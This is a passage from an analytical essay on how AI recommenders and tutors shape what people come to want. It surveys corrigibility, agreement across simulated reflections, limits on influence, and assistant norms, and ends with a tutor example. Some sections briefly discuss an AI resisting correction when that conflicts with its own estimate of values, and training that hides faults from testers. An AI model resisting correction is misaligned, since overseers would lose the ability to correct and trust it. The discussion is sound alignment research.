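Suppose the company behind the newcomer's app accepts that its recommendations will affect what she comes to want. If it switched the app off, colleagues, friends and other apps would influence her instead. The company could build a system that she can correct, that acts only where different versions of her would agree, that limits its influence, or that aims at something other than satisfying her preferences. Each approach depends on an assumption about the preferences she might end up with.

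### Staying open to correction

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it. In *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) uses the word more broadly, for an AI that also keeps its overseer informed, helps her clarify her preferences and leaves her in control. He argues that such an AI needs to know her values only well enough to predict that she would object if it lied to her or ignored the off button.

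Christiano describes an AI that acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, including her preferences about the AI itself. When she presses the off button, it turns off because she wants it to. He contrasts this with an AI that pursues her long-term values and accepts correction only when doing so serves them. If that AI thought she valued music slightly more than she does, it might resist any correction that would lead to less music.

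Most AIs that built a successor would give it their own preferences, mistakes included. A corrigible AI would want its successor to share the overseer's preferences, because it knows she would want it to understand them better. Suppose its estimate of how much she values company is wrong by 20 points, and each new version removes half of the error. After five versions, the error is below 1 point. An AI that copied its own preferences would still be wrong by 20. Christiano concludes that there is a "broad basin of attraction" around corrigibility, so developers only need to get close enough. He calls the argument informal and accepts that some small changes to an AI's design could still move it out of the basin.

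### The overseer's own values

This argument shows at most that the AI will come to share the overseer's preferences. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, replies that those preferences may be distorted. The overseer may give too much weight to a fashionable ideology, refuse to listen to arguments against her moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with her. She may also make innocent mistakes in new situations, such as failing to recognize messages that an AI has optimized to persuade her.

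Dai therefore thinks the argument needs a second broad basin, around the overseer's true values, which would draw her and the AI towards them together. Such a basin would also help other kinds of AI, including those that try to learn human values directly, so corrigibility would lose much of its advantage. One reader doubted that "true values" means anything unless reflection leads fairly reliably to one place. Otherwise, nobody can say what the overseer's preferences distort.

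An AI that learns a person's preferences can also change them as it learns. Suppose the newcomer's taste for climbing is 0.38 and the AI estimates it at 0.5. In each round, the AI corrects its estimate by 40 per cent of the gap, while its recommendations move her taste towards the estimate by 10 per cent of the gap. After one round, the estimate is 0.452 and her taste is 0.392. The gap halves every round, and the two figures converge on 0.404.

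If this happens before her taste has time to drift on its own, her taste will have crossed the dividing point of 0.4 and will grow instead of fading. The AI corrected itself at every step and never resisted her, yet its first mistake determined where she would settle. An engineer who checked only whether the estimate matched her taste would find nothing wrong. Christiano could reply that she would object to this influence if she noticed it, and that a corrigible AI would predict her objection. But she might welcome each of the recommendations that moved her.

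### Reasonable steps to different places

Readers of Dai's essay discussed the same problem on the scale of a society. One asked whether steps that each seemed good and cautious to the people alive at the time could lead to any of several stable outcomes. The AI would help create the society in which the next generation grew up, and that generation would then correct the AI. The reader thought it would be astonishing if this process had only one possible result after many generations.

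The people living in any stable outcome would approve of it, since otherwise they would ask the AI to change course. The reader therefore asked when people today would be right to object to an outcome, and compared two societies they might dislike. In one, people have become far more intelligent and make choices nobody today understands. In the other, they spend their lives stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains. The reader thought people today would be right to object only to the second.

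To tell such cases apart, the reader suggested preferring the future whose people could still survive as hunter-gatherers. This tie-breaker would count against the people with electrodes in their brains. But it could also count against people whose minds work differently and who live well with help from others, which is close to the mistake Barnes found in many judgements about disability. It also wouldn't help us choose between a society of climbers and a society of choristers.

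Other readers were more hopeful. One suggested that the endpoints might differ slightly and "all be OK". For example, an AI might put up a plaque to the community in which it grew up. Another thought the basin might be narrow in some directions and wide in others, so that an AI careful enough to look for mistakes in its own reasoning would stay inside it. This reader thought it was harder to be wrong about general principles of learning than about particular values. Dai doubted that people would be so careful, and estimated that at most three full-time researchers were studying the relevant questions.

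Another reader argued that distorted values are a permanent disaster only if something locks them in, and that corrigibility makes this less likely. Dai disagreed, because an overseer who dislikes hearing objections could use a corrigible AI to make sure she never hears any. Such an AI would also help the leader of the sect keep his members.

### Testing a ship in a lake

Christiano's argument also assumes that people will notice what needs correcting. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* challenges this with an analogy. Engineers who test a new kind of cargo ship in a lake can find and repair every leak that appears there. But their customer needs the ship to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and repairing those leaks won't prepare it for that unless the engineers understand how the ocean differs from the lake. The essay predicts that tests of corrigible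 AI will quickly remove the visible faults and then stop being informative. Training can also hide a fault without removing its cause.

The author accepts that each repair improves the odds a little, and that the remaining risk is hard to estimate without bias. The analogy applies to changes in preferences even if the AI has no hidden goals. In a month of testing, a company can learn that the newcomer finds some clips annoying, but not what kind of person she will be in ten years.

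The researcher Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that it has no other aims to protect. Such an AI would try to empower the person it serves without manipulating her. According to a summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work has tested the idea.

### Acting where the paths agree

Carlsmith suggested that a person's idealized selves might disagree about a lot but all reject certain things. A system could use this by simulating many ways she might reflect, varying what she reads, whom she meets and in what order. It would then act only on conclusions that the resulting selves shared. Coherent extrapolated volition would do something similar for humanity as a whole.

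If 100 simulated versions of the newcomer all wanted her to get out of an expensive loan she had taken out to gamble, the system could help her do so. If 52 of them became climbers and 48 became choristers, it would recommend neither life. This approach assumes only that the endpoints overlap enough to be useful, not that everyone converges.

The level of agreement a system requires affects how often it can act. Suppose each simulated reflection has an independent 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong and producing someone who objects to everything. With 100 simulations, the chance that at least one goes wrong in this way is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A system that required unanimity would therefore usually do nothing, and running more simulations would make inaction more likely. If it required only 95 per cent agreement, a few strange results would rarely stop it, but it would also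 overrule a 5 per cent minority that had noticed something important.

The size of a majority also depends on which paths the designer counts as reflection. Watching conspiracy videos for a year probably should not count as reflection for Bob, but joining a monastery might. A designer who thinks some endpoints are worse will be tempted to leave out the paths that lead to them. If the designer does, the remaining agreement will partly reflect the designer's own opinion.

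The ParetoUD objective lets any possible self block an action, so designers don't have to select paths. But Kanwal and Tran point out that inaction always passes this test, so the system would probably often recommend doing nothing. Comparing only careful reflections allows more action, but designers must then decide which reflections are careful.

When the simulations disagree, the system could show the newcomer the results. She might learn that she would probably become a socialist if she read one philosopher first and a conservative if she read the other first. She may have a view about which order is fairer, or want to read both again. But not everyone has views about how their opinions should form, and the way the system presents the results could also influence her.

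No system can yet reliably simulate years of a person's reflection, so it is hard to know how much people would agree after reflecting. One of Dai's readers suggested studying the question with people. Before a "moral reflection retreat", researchers could ask participants many questions and state their own predictions, then check whether participants' initial views predicted their final ones. If they did, this would suggest that reflection preserves differences more than it removes them. A retreat of a few days could still miss changes that take years.

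### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will change what people want and propose limits on how it may do so. In their approach, Constructive Alignment, a system tries to improve a person's well-being, which it has to estimate, but it may only use strategies that meet five conditions. Each condition has a weakness on its own.

| Condition | What it requires | How a system could meet it and still do harm |
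|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her wants, goals, identity and values stays within a limit | By making her single-minded, as the dean did to Beth |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she does not strongly wish that things had gone differently | By converting her, as the sect did |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where some baseline would have taken them | By using a baseline that is already harmful |
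| Epistemic integrity | Errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences do not grow on average | By changing her tastes and leaving her beliefs alone |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it protects her options | By becoming sure too soon |

The conditions are more useful together. A system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist would win his endorsement, but it would give him false beliefs and move him far from where he would otherwise have been. Diana's training software gives her no false beliefs by telling her to exercise, and it stays within its limit if the baseline is a human trainer, who would tell her the same thing. The conditions can separate these two cases, which the ratings alone could not, because somebody has already decided whether the conspiracy theories are true and what a trainer normally does.

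The third condition is the one that deals most directly with path dependence. At each time t, the system compares the average preferences it expects to produce with those it expects under the baseline. Writing Δ(t) for the distance between the two, the condition requires both

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step. Here T is the last step, B limits the total influence and δ limits the influence at any one time.

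The length of the test can decide whether an app passes. In the climbing model, suppose the newcomer's taste would be 0.38 without the app and the app raises it to 0.42. The gap is 0.04 at first, 0.13 after 5 units of time, 0.41 after 10 and 0.85 after 15. If δ is 0.2, the app passes a test that stops after 5 units and fails one that continues to 10.

Comparing averages can also hide large effects. Suppose her interest in singing would stay at 0.5 without the app, and the app pushes it to 0 or 1 on a coin toss. The average is still 0.5, so Δ is zero even though the app always moves her interest as far as possible. A developer could avoid this by comparing the full distribution of outcomes with and without the app.

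Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch and report no tests of a working system. They leave open how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how large the limits should be and which baseline to use. They judge endorsement by the person's final preferences, although they mention asking her over a longer period instead. Because some people already suffer from addiction or discrimination, Kanwal and Tran accept that staying close to what would have happened anyway is sometimes the wrong aim. Their conditions restrict how preferences change without specifying where they should end up, but choosing a baseline still requires some opinion about which outcomes are best.

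### The norms of a good assistant

Some researchers think developers should stop treating preferences as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people's preferences come from their values and reasons, and so are only a partial guide to what matters to them. If someone's preferences changed only because she learned more facts, an AI could aim for what she would want if she were better informed. This does not help when her values change, because her later preferences may be no better informed than her earlier ones.

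They propose that an AI should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. They think developers already do something like this but describe it differently. People who compare chatbots' answers for a developer usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it suits their own lives.

On their account, a good assistant stays uncertain about what a person values. It accepts that some choices are hard and helps her make them without pretending to know which option is better. It lets her values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, but does not manipulate or restrict them, and it respects other people's values too. If the newcomer asked whether to try the climbing wall or the choir, it would tell her about both and leave the decision to her. If Alice, who had asked for help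 with her diet, then wanted to order a pizza, it could remind her why she had asked for that help before helping her order.

This approach suits lives that are on a par, because the assistant does not have to rank them. It is less helpful when someone has to say whether a change in values was legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to do this, and that society will have to decide what a good assistant is. Roles also have histories, so an assistant like this in 1950 might have learned from the medical norms of the time that a good doctor tries to cure gay men.

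### Asking which values are wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a way to collect values from many people. A chatbot interviews each person about a choice they made and asks what they paid attention to. Someone choosing a restaurant where she could reconnect with an old friend may have checked that it was open and that it was quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second counts as a value, because she cares about intimacy for its own sake. The chatbot records each value on a "values card". Two people who both say they value honesty may produce quite different cards, one about admitting doubt and another about speaking from the heart.

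Participants then compare two cards for a particular situation and say which value is wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might capture what was really important about the other, or balance it with something else. The comparisons form a network called a moral graph. The researchers hope this will let an AI follow people's moral learning without assuming any ultimate moral standard.

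Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions, including one about abortion advice. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent said they felt well represented and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often came out as the wisest, although nobody had labelled these people as experts. The researchers did not train an AI on the results, which they left to future work.

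The participants' approval is good evidence that the process seemed fair to them, but weaker evidence that the graph points towards better values. People tend to describe any change in their own values as learning, so researchers would need to record the direction in which each person's values had changed, as with the judges in Mill's test.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends this line of work to companies and governments. A social media platform may reduce a person's wish for connection to a count of daily users, then to advertising views, then to quarterly revenue. A company that watches only revenue might replace a good assistant with a worse one without realising that anything had been lost. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which describe what people care about and why. A simple ranking of preferences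 cannot distinguish a woman who puts her career first out of ambition from one who does so under pressure.

They hope such models will also distinguish value changes that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. This would be very useful, but it raises Carlsmith's question of which kind of reflection should count. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

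### A tutor for music or mathematics

Leila, a ten-year-old with an after-school software tutor, likes music and mathematics about equally. The tutor can steer her towards either subject by giving her easier exercises and more praise in it, because early success will make her practise more. This example isn't worked through in any of the proposals above. The rules in the table are inferred from the arguments about the four cases, and a reader who weighs those arguments differently could reach other rules.

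| Case | What the tutor may do | What it must disclose | What it must leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: every standpoint rates the two subjects the same | Start with the one it teaches better | That it chose the order, and why | A change of subject |
| Mirrored: she would come to prefer whichever she took up | Offer a proper trial of both | That a trial may change what she wants, and whether the company gains from either | The choice between them |
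| Regretted: an intensive violin course that pupils later wish they had never taken | Advise against it, or refuse to teach it | The evidence from earlier pupils | Gentler ways to learn music |
| Endorsed but worse: a contented violinist who cannot check her change | Insist on basic arithmetic | Whose standard it is using | Whether she enjoys mathematics, and how far she takes it |

The tutor has the most freedom in the equal case, because steering Leila does her no harm. In the mirrored case she would also be content with either subject, but whichever she took up, she would later care a great deal about which one it was. It would therefore be wrong to choose the violin for her on the grounds that violinists keep their subscriptions longer. Her later gratitude would not justify the choice either, since she would be grateful whichever subject the tutor chose.

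The arithmetic rule depends on the claim that some abilities are useful in almost any life. A violinist needs to count her earnings even if she dislikes algebra. The same argument does not justify making her love mathematics, or stopping her music lessons until she does. The tutor may also correct factual mistakes, even if this changes what she wants. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' educational preferences can depend on inaccurate folk theories, and that correcting these theories changes the preferences. If Leila avoids mathematics because she thinks nobody can improve at it, telling her that people can improve steers her, but it also gives her a better basis for choosing.

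Disclosure alone is not enough, because warnings did little to protect people from biased writing assistants and are unlikely to protect a ten-year-old any better. Her parents can make some decisions for her, but Dai's objection applies to them too. If parents wanted a prodigy, a tutor that simply obeyed them could efficiently turn their child into one. Her parents may reasonably choose violin lessons, but the tutor should not help them hide from her that she is good at mathematics.

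The tutor will rarely know which case it is in. If it is unsure, it should begin with steps that are easy to reverse, but if it never lets Leila commit to one subject, she may not become really good at either. Suppose she can practise for 250 hours a year until she is sixteen, or 1,500 hours in all, and needs 1,000 hours in a subject to become really good at it. If she divides her time equally for all six years, she gets 750 hours in each subject and reaches the standard in neither. If she divides it equally for one year and then chooses, she still gets 1,375 hours in her chosen subject.

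### Every default steers

Somebody has to choose Leila's first lesson, and whichever subject comes first will have an advantage. Kanwal and Tran conclude that a system which structures people's choices is never neutral. Even asking Leila what she wants can influence her answer. They cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients would survive than when told how many would die, although the probabilities were the same.

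Even if neutrality is impossible, rules against steering still have a purpose, and the tutor isn't free to push Leila towards whatever it thinks best. All teaching influences the pupil, but putting music first on a list is very different from secretly making every mathematics exercise too hard. Influences differ in size, in how easily the pupil can undo them, in whether she would object if she knew, and in who gains from them.

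The tutor can also avoid pushing every pupil the same way by choosing the first subject at random. Suppose that 70 per cent of pupils who start with music go on to choose it, compared with 30 per cent of those who start with mathematics. If starting with a subject never puts anyone off it, 30 per cent of pupils would choose music and 30 per cent mathematics whichever they started with. The first lesson decides for the other 40 per cent, or 400 children in a school of 1,000. The tutor still influences each of these children under random assignment, but the company can't steer all 400 towards music.

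A random default is a poor choice when one endpoint is worse, so whether Leila learns arithmetic shouldn't be left to chance. Doing nothing is also a default, and whether it is a good one depends on what would influence her instead. If the tutor recommends nothing, she may follow a thoughtful teacher or an advertisement for the intensive violin course.

The company could learn more by following the 1,000 pupils for years, including those who later switched subjects in either direction. If the pupils who happened to start with music were as satisfied at twenty-five as those who started with mathematics, and had the abilities they needed, that would be some evidence that the first lesson had done no harm, though the company would still not know which 400 children would have chosen differently.
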